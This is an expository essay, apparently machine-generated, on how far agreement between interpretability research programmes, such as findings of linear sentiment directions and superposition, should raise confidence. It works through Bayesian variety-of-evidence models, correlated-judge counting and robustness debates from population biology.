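# How much agreement between independent research programmes should raise confidence in interpretability findings

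## What it means for research programmes to agree about a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the details of that arithmetic without anyone writing them by hand, so the people who build a network do not know how it works. Two ideas now guide much of the research, that networks store concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers and that they store more concepts than that space has dimensions. Groups with different motives and methods arrived at both ideas. How strongly their agreement suggests that the ideas are true depends on what exactly the groups agree about and how each of them reached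 its conclusions.

One example is sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in small open language models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a named property from a network's internal numbers, to tell favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones. The probe's weights defined a direction in the space of those numbers. They also ran a steering experiment, in which they pushed a model's internal numbers towards the unfavourable end of a sentiment direction while it was continuing a warm film review. The continuations grew steadily more negative. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, applied a third method, a sparse autoencoder, to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.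 A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's internal numbers without sentiment labels. The dictionary entries that ranked highest for sentiment tended to lie closest to the direction of a sentiment probe.

The third report adds a fair amount of evidence against the worry that the probe's direction came from quirks in the labelled examples. The autoencoder was trained without labels, so its dictionary might have contained nothing near that direction, but it did. This does not rule out the worry, because Liu and colleagues ranked the dictionary entries with the same activations that trained the probe. The third report adds almost nothing on whether Gemma represents sentiment as a direction in the first place, because all three instruments can only find directions. If Gemma kept sentiment on a curve, none of them could have returned a curve.

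### Activations, features and directions

At each layer, a network's state for each word of the input is a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activations. The list is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In current language models, that space has thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as favourable sentiment, the past tense, or the fact that a city is a capital.

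An example with two neurons shows what it means for a feature to be a direction. Suppose the activations average (2, 1) on unfavourable reviews and (5, 5) on favourable ones. The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and dividing it by its length gives the sentiment direction u = (0.6, 0.8). We can score the sentiment of a new text by multiplying its activations by u entry by entry and adding the results. Activations of (5, 5) score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, while (2, 1) scores 2. We can change the sentiment from unfavourable to favourable by adding the arrow, since (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5).

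Neither neuron here is "the sentiment neuron". If another property, such as the length of the text, shifts the activations by (4, −3), at right angles to u, the unfavourable review at (2, 1) moves to (6, −2). The first neuron's activation triples, but the sentiment score is still 2. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is polysemantic. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such neurons occur in brains as well as in artificial networks. Researchers gave up on reading networks one neuron at a time mainly because polysemantic neurons are so common.

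A linear probe learns a flat boundary between activations with a property and activations without it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the vector perpendicular to that boundary serves as the feature's direction. Steering adds a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the network runs. Activation patching is more targeted and replaces specific activations in one run with those from another. Tigges and colleagues stored a model's activations on a favourable sentence, then ran the model on a matching unfavourable sentence and pasted in the stored activations one component at a time to see where the output changed. In a narrower version, they pasted in only the part that lay along the sentiment direction.

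A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from its dictionary. The one in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 32,768 entries and uses 50 at a time. As a third method, it did more than confirm the other two methods' results. It split the direction that separated refusals to answer from wrong answers into a set of entries, which a probe alone would not have done, and only one of those entries, number 2191, carried the causal effect.

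*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of computations, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are flows of information. A circuit therefore describes processing, whereas a feature describes content. Tigges and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that processes short film reviews using nine attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb and write a summary of it at the last occurrence of the word "movie". Others read from all three places to produce the verdict.

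The linear representation hypothesis claims that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between a strong form, in which networks represent *all* the features they use this way, and a weak form, in which they represent *some* of them this way. Researchers have refuted the strong form with several counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, but counterexamples can't refute the weak form because it allows for exceptions. Agreement on the weak form is therefore easy to reach. Two groups can both support it with different features in different layers of different models and have no finding in common. Lee and colleagues want every claim of this kind to name its model, location in the network, feature and data, so that others can tell whether two groups have found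 the same thing.

Superposition is the claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two neurons are again enough for an example, with three features at equal angles around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which is correct if negative readings are treated as zero. If the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 when it should read 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present. So the scheme works as long as few features occur at once.

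Overlap between directions does not by itself prove superposition. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. But warmth and empathy are related ideas, and the study's 1,036 directions are far fewer than the model's dimensions, so the overlap may come from related meanings rather than a shortage of dimensions.

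### Reading a feature and using it

Two claims often travel under the one phrase "the network represents sentiment". Lee and colleagues call them formation and use. Formation means that a linear reader can recover the feature from the activations. In their definition, some table of weights W and some offset b must exist such that

E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation vector for text x, y(x) the correct label, ℓ a penalty for error, E the average over a stated collection of texts, and ε the error that the researcher will tolerate. Use means that the rest of the network acts on that information: a specified change to the representation must produce the matching change in the output.

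A probe can recover information that later layers don't use at all. If the layer after the two-neuron layer reads only along (0.8, −0.6), a probe along u still distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but adding the sentiment arrow (3, 4) changes what the next layer receives by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which compares emotion directions with sentiment in a Qwen model, uses probes to measure whether sentiment is recoverable, but does not claim from them that the unmodified model uses it.

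Even where both claims hold, the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best direction for changing it, because reading works better when noisy neurons get less weight. Suppose that within each class of review the first neuron has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The Fisher discriminant, the standard method for separating two classes, divides each entry of (3, 4) by the variance of its neuron. The result, (0.33, 4), has a cosine of about 0.85 with u and gives the first neuron very little weight, even though the concept moves both neurons.

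Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for probing and steering in three current models from different families. They built a continuous range of directions from a noise-adjusted probe to the plain difference of averages. They tested each direction both as a probe and for steering, with steering strengths set to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best nearer the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the plain difference by 27–56%, but this advantage shrank or vanished with matched texts.

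So when a probing study and a steering study both report "a sentiment direction", they may agree that the model represents sentiment but disagree about which direction represents it. The patching results of Tigges and colleagues also varied with the direction used. In a Pythia model, swapping activations along the probe's direction flipped 86.4% of predictions on their template sentences but only 16.8% on real film reviews. A direction they had optimised for its effect on the output flipped 100% and 53.5%. A random direction flipped almost none, so the directions do matter causally, but how much they matter depends on which one is used and which text it is tested on.

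Successful steering shows that a network can respond to a direction, but not that the direction affects only one concept or that the network normally responds to it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built sentences with known sentiment, tense, voice and subject area, and found that most autoencoder features tracked only one of these, yet steering the best feature for one concept still shifted others. A model that responds to a large artificial change to its activations may also never undergo such a change in ordinary use, a risk that Tigges and colleagues acknowledge in their own steering test. Patching comes nearer to testing what the network normally does, because it inserts values that the network itself has produced.

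### Replication, triangulation and convergence

Replication means repeating a study with the same method. It catches mistakes and chance results, but not flaws in the method itself. Triangulation means testing one claim with methods that would fail for different reasons. For example, a probe for sentiment may detect something that merely accompanies sentiment, while steering may push the network into states it never otherwise enters. A claim that passes both tests has therefore passed two tests with different weaknesses. Convergence means that two or more research programmes, lines of work with their own aims, methods and people, report the same finding. A single laboratory can triangulate, and a dozen programmes can converge even if they all use the same flawed method.

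One kind of agreement is easy to mistake for another. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction using five methods: the difference of averages, clustering, a logistic-regression probe, principal component analysis (which finds the line along which the data vary most), and a search for the direction with the greatest effect on the output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five results ranged from 0.726 to 0.991, while none of the five had a cosine above 0.024 with a random direction. They concluded that all five were noisy approximations of a single direction.

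All five directions came from the same small set of adjectives in the same template sentence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. If the favourable adjectives on that list also happened to be, say, more colloquial, every method could have picked up that difference. The comparison rules out that the direction is an accident of one algorithm, but not that it is an accident of the word list. The test on real film reviews better addresses that possibility, because people outside the study wrote and labelled those texts. The flip rates in that test were much lower.

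*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) provides a smaller example. Two steering methods produced nearly parallel vectors, with cosines above 0.85 on almost every task, and the paper describes them as having "independently" converged. But both methods build their vectors towards targets made of autoencoder features. A third method, the plain difference of averages, mostly had cosines below 0.3 with the paper's own method. The two methods that agreed were also the most alike in construction. This doesn't make the vectors wrong, since different vectors may steer the same concept, but the comparison doesn't show that the methods converged independently.

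### Networks that resemble one another

Researchers also use "convergence" to mean that *networks* come to resemble each other, regardless of what researchers believe about them. *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that as networks grow, their representations become more similar, even when one network learns from images and another from text, because both are approaching a shared statistical model of the world.

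Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the experiment behind the convergence claim. The experiment compared five vision models with eleven language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Activations cannot be compared directly across networks because their neurons do not correspond, so the experiment compared neighbours. For each picture, it identified the ten pictures with the nearest activations in the vision model, and for that picture's caption, the ten captions with the nearest activations in the language model. The score is the share of items on both lists, and it rose as the models became more capable.

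Researchers dispute how far the resemblance goes. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 pictures, two models may match on nearest neighbours because the pool contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In their reading, image and text models share broad categories but arrange the detail differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that several popular similarity measures give higher scores to wider and deeper networks even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are near each other remained. However, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and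 What Does It Mean?*, recovered the link between alignment and capability in newer language models by using cleaner, more informative captions. Their picture–text scores reached a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Even if the hypothesis were entirely true, it would not show that interpretability researchers describe the networks correctly. A neighbour list records which items are close together, but not the shape they form. Two networks that both arrange the days of the week in a circle would match perfectly, even though the strong linear hypothesis would be false of both. Rotating every activation in one network would also leave the score unchanged, while changing every direction in that network. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) therefore distinguishes similarity from a stronger property, alignment, which measures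 that ignore rotation cannot detect. Two languages inside a model are aligned when they encode shared information along the same directions, so that a reader trained on one works on the other without refitting.

A second reason concerns the method. If a probe misdescribes one network, it will very likely misdescribe a near-copy in the same way, and finding the same "feature" in ten similar networks then repeats the error ten times. A correct account of one network is also more likely to hold for another that resembles it, but this may depend on the kind of claim, because networks may be more alike in how one can read a concept than in how one can change it. When Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model to another, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairings, though nine of the pairings were inconclusive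 by the criteria they had set in advance.

Researchers, unlike networks, can also agree for reasons that have little to do with what they study. They may share an assumption. Groups that look only for directions will report only directions, and Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers invoking the linear hypothesis take it as a premise to justify their tools. Researchers may also share a tool. Mueller and colleagues chose their two models because public autoencoders already existed for them, and a defect in one of those autoencoders would affect every study that used it. Finally, researchers may share an incentive. If clean directions get published and failed searches do not, the published studies will agree more than the experiments did.

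## How much two agreeing reports should raise belief: the probability models

Agreement between groups that share an assumption, a tool or an incentive is worth less than the same agreement between groups with nothing in common, and Bayes' rule lets us work out how much less. In its odds form the rule is

odds of h after the evidence = odds of h before it × P(evidence | h) / P(evidence | not h),

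where h is a hypothesis, its odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and P(evidence | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into three to one, which moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.75. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was.

Suppose two groups both report in favour of h, and call their reports e₁ and e₂. The likelihood ratio of the pair is

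[P(e₁ | h) / P(e₁ | not h)] × [P(e₂ | h and e₁) / P(e₂ | not h and e₁)].

The right-hand bracket is what the agreement adds. If the reports are independent given whether h is true, the bracket is the likelihood ratio of e₂ on its own. The ratios then multiply, so two reports with likelihood ratios of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, and ten have a combined ratio of 59,049. If the two groups tested the same thing and share every fault, e₁ makes e₂ certain whether or not h is true, so the bracket equals 1 and the second report adds nothing.

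Independence in this sense allows the reports to correlate. Two accurate thermometers agree all day because both follow the temperature, and that does not count against them. The damage comes from a tendency to be wrong together. (Some philosophers would drop probabilistic independence altogether. Jonah Schupbach asks instead whether a new method can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones left open.)

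### Reports from sources that may be faulty

Most pairs of reports fall between these extremes. The philosophers Claveau and Grenier model such pairs in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In their model, researchers test a hypothesis h only through its consequences. A consequence c holds with probability p if h is true and with a lower probability q if h is false. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports correctly whether c holds. An unreliable source always gives the same report, whatever the facts. That report is positive with probability α and negative otherwise.

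In interpretability, h might be the claim that a language model stores sentiment as a direction and uses it. One consequence is that pushing the activations along the proposed direction changes the tone of the output. This may not happen even if h is true, perhaps because the researchers have the wrong direction, so p is below 1. It may also happen when h is false, because a network can respond to a push that never occurs in ordinary use, so q is above 0. The source is everything that could spoil the study, such as its word list, code or public autoencoder.

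The probability that a source is stuck on "yes" is b = α(1 − r). If h is true, a positive report can come from a reliable source when the consequence holds (probability pr) or from a source stuck on "yes" (probability b). If h is false, q replaces p. The likelihood ratio for one positive report is therefore (pr + b)/(qr + b). There are four cases for two positive reports.

- If the reports share both the source and the consequence, the second must repeat the first, so the ratio stays the same.
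- If two separate sources test one consequence, both reports are positive with probability (r + b)² when the consequence holds and b² when it does not. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives p(r² + 2rb) + b² for a true h.
- If one source tests two consequences, it must either be reliable and find that both hold, with probability p²r, or be stuck on "yes", with probability b.
- If the reports share neither, the single-report ratio is squared.

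Suppose belief in h starts at 0.5, and p = 0.9, q = 0.2, r = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so b = 0.2.

| Reports | Likelihood ratio | Value | Belief in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | (pr + b) / (qr + b) | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Two, same source, same consequence | (pr + b) / (qr + b) | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Two, separate sources, same consequence | (p(r² + 2rb) + b²) / (q(r² + 2rb) + b²) | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Two, same source, separate consequences | (p²r + b) / (q²r + b) | 3.1 | 0.75 |
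| Two, separate sources, separate consequences | (pr + b)² / (qr + b)² | 5.3 | 0.84 |

Claveau and Grenier invert these ratios, putting the probability under a false hypothesis in the numerator, so a smaller number in their table means stronger support.

Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction with five methods, all run on one word list, so their results come close to the "same source, same consequence" row. If a laboratory uses one set of labelled texts to probe for sentiment and then steer with it, its results belong in the "same source, separate consequences" row. Results from two laboratories that each run a steering test with their own texts and code belong in the row for separate sources.

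Adding more reports of the same kind soon brings the ratio close to a limit. One source can never supply a ratio above (r + b)/b, which is 4 in this example, however many consequences it tests, because its reports can never rule out that it always says "yes". Separate sources that all test the same consequence can never supply more than p/q, or 4.5, because they can only establish that the consequence holds. For example, twenty groups with twenty data sets could establish beyond doubt that probes can read sentiment from a model's activations, but how much this supports the claim that the model uses a sentiment direction would still depend on how often sentiment is readable in models that do not use one.

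### Agreement between weak methods

Independence does little when a method gives positive reports almost regardless of whether h is true. With p and q as before, but r = 0.3 and α = 0.95, the method gives a positive report 93.5% of the time if h is true and 72.5% of the time if h is false. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Two reports with separate sources and separate consequences, the best case in the table, have a combined ratio of only 1.7 and bring belief to 0.62. Ten such reports, all fully independent, are needed to reach a ratio of about 12.7, whereas three independent reports from the better method in the table reach 12.4.

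For this reason, improving one study can raise belief as much as repeating it elsewhere. In the worked example, raising a single source's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the strength of its evidence from 2.3 to 3.7. Adding a separate source that tests the same consequence instead increases the combined strength to 3.6.

Incentives to publish positive results raise α, because they favour faulty studies whose fault produced a finding. In the worked example, raising α alone from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the figure for one report from 2.3 to 1.8. For the extreme case, Claveau and Grenier discuss the shortcut of disregarding a positive report from a source that almost certainly gives positive reports regardless of the truth. Researchers have to measure a method's false-positive rate to know whether this case applies.

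### Why more varied evidence can support a hypothesis less

The common intuition about agreement, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier distinguish variety in the sources from variety in the consequences of the hypothesis being tested. In their model, replacing one shared source with two fully separate ones always increases the support from two positive reports, as does separating both the sources and the consequences. Separating only the consequences sometimes reduces that support.

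One example has a single source, with p = 0.5, q = 0.01, r = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The consequence holds half the time if h is true but 1% of the time if h is false, so finding that it holds is strong evidence for h. One positive report gives a likelihood ratio of 8.5, and repeating the same test doesn't change it. If the same source instead reports that a different consequence of the same kind also holds, the ratio falls to 5.5, so the additional positive report lowers belief in h from 0.89 to 0.85.

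The reason lies in what the extra report suggests about the source. If h is true and the source is reliable, both consequences hold only a quarter of the time. A source stuck on "yes" gives two positive reports every time. Two successes on tests that even a true hypothesis often fails therefore look a little too good, and the probability that the source is stuck on "yes" rises from 0.18 after one report to 0.31 after two. With a shared source, separate consequences give more support only if

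rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0.

This can fail only when p is less than 1 − q, that is, when the test is more likely to come out negative if h is false than positive if h is true. Many good tests are like this, and they were the more common kind in a review of medical screening that Claveau and Grenier cite.

Separate sources remove the problem in this example. With two sources, the ratio is 39 if both test the same consequence and 72 if they test different ones. So an interpretability team that passes several demanding tests with one pipeline would do well to have someone else build a second pipeline before adding another test.

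Claveau and Grenier find that, contrary to the thesis, separate consequences give less support in 28% of the allowed combinations of p, q, r and α when the source is shared, and in 18% when the sources are separate. Nobody knows how real studies are spread across these combinations, so the percentages are not the chances that a given study will meet the problem. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis survives as a rule of thumb with exceptions, which seems right for consequences. Their result for completely separate sources has no exceptions, but it depends on how the model describes a faulty source.

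### Random faults and systematic faults

The debate began with a different model of an unreliable source. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat such a source as a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a each time, independently of the facts and of its own earlier reports. Repeating the same test with the same source then adds evidence, because a randomiser might well have given a different answer. In the worked example, with a = 0.5, the repeat raises the ratio from 2.3 to 2.9, while using separate sources raises it to 3.6.

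Two positive reports can, however, be stronger evidence when they come from one instrument than from two. Bovens and Hartmann show that, when both reports concern a single consequence of the hypothesis, this happens whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than ½. The instruments must therefore be probably unreliable, and an unreliable one must give positive reports less than half the time. With r and a both at 0.2, and p and q as in the worked example, two positive reports have a likelihood ratio of 2.9 if they come from one instrument and 2.6 if they come from separate instruments. An instrument that reports at random and seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so two positive reports from one instrument are good evidence that it works. Separate instruments give only one report each, which is weaker evidence that either works.

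Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to the randomiser and introduced the stuck source, which the later model with Grenier also uses. If the source is stuck and the numbers are otherwise the same, a repeat from one instrument leaves the ratio at 1.7, while separate instruments still raise it to 2.6. The stuck source fits much of interpretability better, since a shared word list or autoencoder carries the same defect into every study. The randomiser fairly describes some other faults, such as an unlucky random start in training, and rerunning the analysis is a sensible check against those.

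The choice of model also affects what researchers learn by testing an instrument on known cases. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of trying out an archaeological dating technique on artefacts that have their dates chiselled into them. Suppose the source in the worked example passes one such check, where the right answer is "yes". If its possible fault is randomness, the ratio for its next positive report rises from 2.3 to 2.9. If its possible fault is being stuck, the ratio stays at 2.3, because a source stuck on "yes" would also pass. Passing a negative control, where the right answer is "no", rules out that fault and raises the ratio to 4.5, which is the ceiling for any number of separate sources testing the same consequence. This shows that a negative control can be valuable, although the calculation is idealised because it assumes that a source stuck on "yes" is stuck in every case.

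Bovens and Hartmann also consider instruments whose reliability depends on a theory related to the hypothesis. Interpretability has this problem because linear probes and sparse autoencoders can only find directions, so a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis is also a reason to doubt the tools. Suppose that an instrument works with probability 0.8 if h is true and 0.2 if h is false, that it gives a positive report with probability a = 0.5 when it does not work, and that the tested consequence holds exactly when h is true. If h has a prior probability of 0.5, one positive report has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The ratio would be 3 if the instrument were equally reliable overall but its reliability were independent of h. The link lowers the ratio because the instrument is more likely to be broken when h is false, and only a broken instrument can give a false positive. If the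 prior is 0.1, the link raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.25, because the instrument is much more likely to work if h is true than it is on average.

Both descriptions assume that a reliable source never errs and that an unreliable one is completely cut off from the facts. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, drop both assumptions. Their reliable source makes random errors. Their biased source does not always give positive reports, but it gives them more often than the reliable one, whether h is true or false. The thesis still fails, though over a considerably smaller range of parameter values than in the earlier models. It fails where the biased source has a lower ratio of false positives to true positives than the reliable one. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, their summary of the work, notes that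 this condition does not depend on how likely the source is to be biased.

The exception can be very narrow. For example, a reliable study might detect a true effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. Repetition with one source would then raise belief more than agreement between two only if a biased study that never misses a true effect gave false positives between 5% and 6.25% of the time. Researchers usually worry about stronger biases than that.

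Osimani and Landes also account for the suspicion, which the randomiser model leaves out, that a long run of perfect results is too good to be true. Suppose the reliable study is as above, the biased version gives a positive report 99% of the time whether or not h is true, and the source is 90% likely to be reliable. One positive report then multiplies the odds of h by 5.7 and two together multiply them by 6.7, but ten in a row multiply them by only 2.1. A reliable study would give ten straight positives only about 11% of the time even if h were true, so the run mainly suggests bias. A method that has never failed to find the feature its users wanted should prompt the same suspicion.

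### Partly independent sources

Real sources are seldom completely shared or completely independent. Two teams may write their own code but train on the same public data. Claveau proposed a scale between these extremes. He found that a small move towards independence reduced support in some cases, although complete independence always increased it. For a single consequence, this reduction occurred only when a source's chance of being reliable was below about 18%. Claveau and Grenier applied the same scale to separate consequences and found such reversals at every level of reliability.

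Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that the scale assigns negative probabilities at some points. For one set of values, the probability that one source is biased towards "yes" and the other towards "no" is about −0.15%. Landes replaced the scale with a mixture that treats the sources as fully separate with weight λ and as fully shared with weight 1 − λ. With this change, support in Claveau's model rises steadily with λ. If the two sources in the worked example test one consequence and are halfway between shared and separate, the ratio is 2.75, compared with 2.3 for fully shared sources and 3.6 for fully separate ones.

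This defence of the thesis is limited, as Landes acknowledges. It removes the failures that came from the scale, but not those that Bovens and Hartmann or Osimani and Landes found by comparing one source with two. The example in which a positive report on a new consequence lowered belief also remains, because it compared only complete sharing with complete separation. The mixture is only one of many possible scales, but it gives no reason to fear that a partial step towards independence will backfire where a complete one would help.

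### Counting correlated sources

The models so far deal with two yes-or-no reports. For a larger group of sources that each give a number, statisticians have a simpler measure. Suppose that n sources estimate the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates then has error variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

An average of m *independent* estimates would have error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources,

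m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As the number of sources n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so sources correlated at 0.5 can never count as more than 2. The limit exists because averaging shrinks the part of the error specific to each source but not the part they all share.

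Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this way of counting for information sources in general, with special attention to normally distributed errors. They described the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula itself to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. The formula assumes equally accurate sources, the same correlation between every pair, and no bias that shifts the whole group. If there is such a bias, the effective number is too high.

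The correlation in the formula is between errors, which outsiders can rarely observe. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects several correlations between the judgements themselves, which are easier to find. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Studies of economic modelling reported correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, and studies of sports forecasting 0.84 to 0.97. These figures probably overstate the correlation between errors, because the judgements of experts who are all nearly right also correlate highly.

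Low correlation between experts can also mislead, because it may come from noise rather than independence. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts weight and combine the same pieces of information, with some random noise. Two experts who use identical information and identical weights correlate at only 0.5 if the noise in each judgement is as large as the signal. Overlap among the pieces of information had the strongest influence on correlation in the model. By that reasoning, two interpretability groups that use different methods but the same few open models and public data sets may be less independent than they appear.

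Researchers who use language models as judges have recently measured correlated error directly. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Unanimous verdicts were therefore right 90.9% of the time, or odds of about ten to one, whereas independent errors would have made them right 99.99% of the time, or about ten thousand to one. The effective number of judges describes this result well, since two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy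 would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong answers.

Difficult items explain little of the correlation. Kohli sorted the items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar but smaller loss, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on two data sets and 0.71 on another, which imply ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. The data set with the highest correlation took its reference labels from GPT-4, so agreement there may partly reflect a standard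 the judges share with GPT-4.

These panels show that members can make the same mistakes even when their makers and prompts differ, but the panels' values of ρ do not apply to research programmes. Kohli could estimate ρ from a thousand questions with accepted answers. Interpretability has few such questions, so anyone who estimates the effective number of independent programmes has to guess the correlation from what the programmes visibly share.

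## Arguments for and against robustness, tested on cases from older sciences

Scientists in older fields also relied on agreement between imperfect methods, and they too mostly had to guess how much their methods shared. Philosophers of science call a result robust if it stays the same when the model, the method or the assumptions behind it change. The best-known defence of robust results comes from the population biologist Richard Levins. Every mathematical model of an animal population leaves things out, so a modeller can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In 1966 Levins proposed building several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to similar results, those results probably come from the shared biology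 rather than the simplifications.

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea of robustness from models to anything that people can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, repeats Wimsatt's arithmetic. If each of n methods misleads with probability p, and the methods fail independently, they all mislead with probability pⁿ. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, quote Wimsatt's warning about "illusory robustness", which arises when scientists assume independence with little evidence.

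*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) uses the example of weighing scales to explain why agreement among measurements differs from agreement among theoretical models. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the obvious explanation is that the person on them weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings. A theoretical model's result, however, follows from its assumptions whether or not they are true, so the truth of the result doesn't explain why several false models reach it. Interpretability has evidence of both sorts. A probe's readings come from a real network's activations, much as a scale's come from the weight on it, while the small artificial networks that researchers build to study superposition are closer to Levins's models.

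### Agreement among models

The standard example is the Volterra principle, according to which a poison that harms predators and prey alike leaves more prey and fewer predators. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the simplest model is

dV/dt = rV − aVP,

dP/dt = abVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, a the rate at which predators attack, b their efficiency in turning food into offspring, and m their death rate. The two populations balance at V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. The poison lowers r and raises m, so V goes up and P goes down. With r = 1, a = 0.1 and b = m = 0.5, the balance point is 10 prey and 10 predators. A poison that takes 0.2 off r and adds 0.2 to m moves it to 14 prey and 8 predators.

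In this model, prey without predators would multiply forever, which no real animal does. If the land can feed at most 100 prey, the same poison moves the balance from 10 prey and 9 predators to 14 and 6.9. The numbers differ from those in the model without a limit, but prey still increase and predators still decrease. Houkes and colleagues add that simulations of individual animals, which use no population equations, also produce the effect.

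Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that we can learn about nature from such agreement only if one of the agreeing models is true. If every model implies a certain result and one of them is true, the result must be true, but if they are all false, they can all imply the same falsehood, perhaps because of something they have in common. Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Suppose some result holds however far these people can see across the board. We can conclude that it holds in a real city only if we have reason to think that one of the models we tried is right for that city. If people there mostly live where they can afford the rent, varying the range of vision won't give us the right model.

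Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) answers the objection by claiming less for agreement. Modellers find a result that several models share, identify the core assumption that the models also share, and state what Weisberg calls a robust theorem: other things being equal, if the core holds, the result follows. They then look for conditions under which the core would not produce the result. In the example, the core is that predators reduce the number of prey and prey increase the number of predators. Agreement among the models helps to establish that this core leads to the Volterra effect, but modellers need evidence from a particular sea to tell whether the core is true of the fish there.

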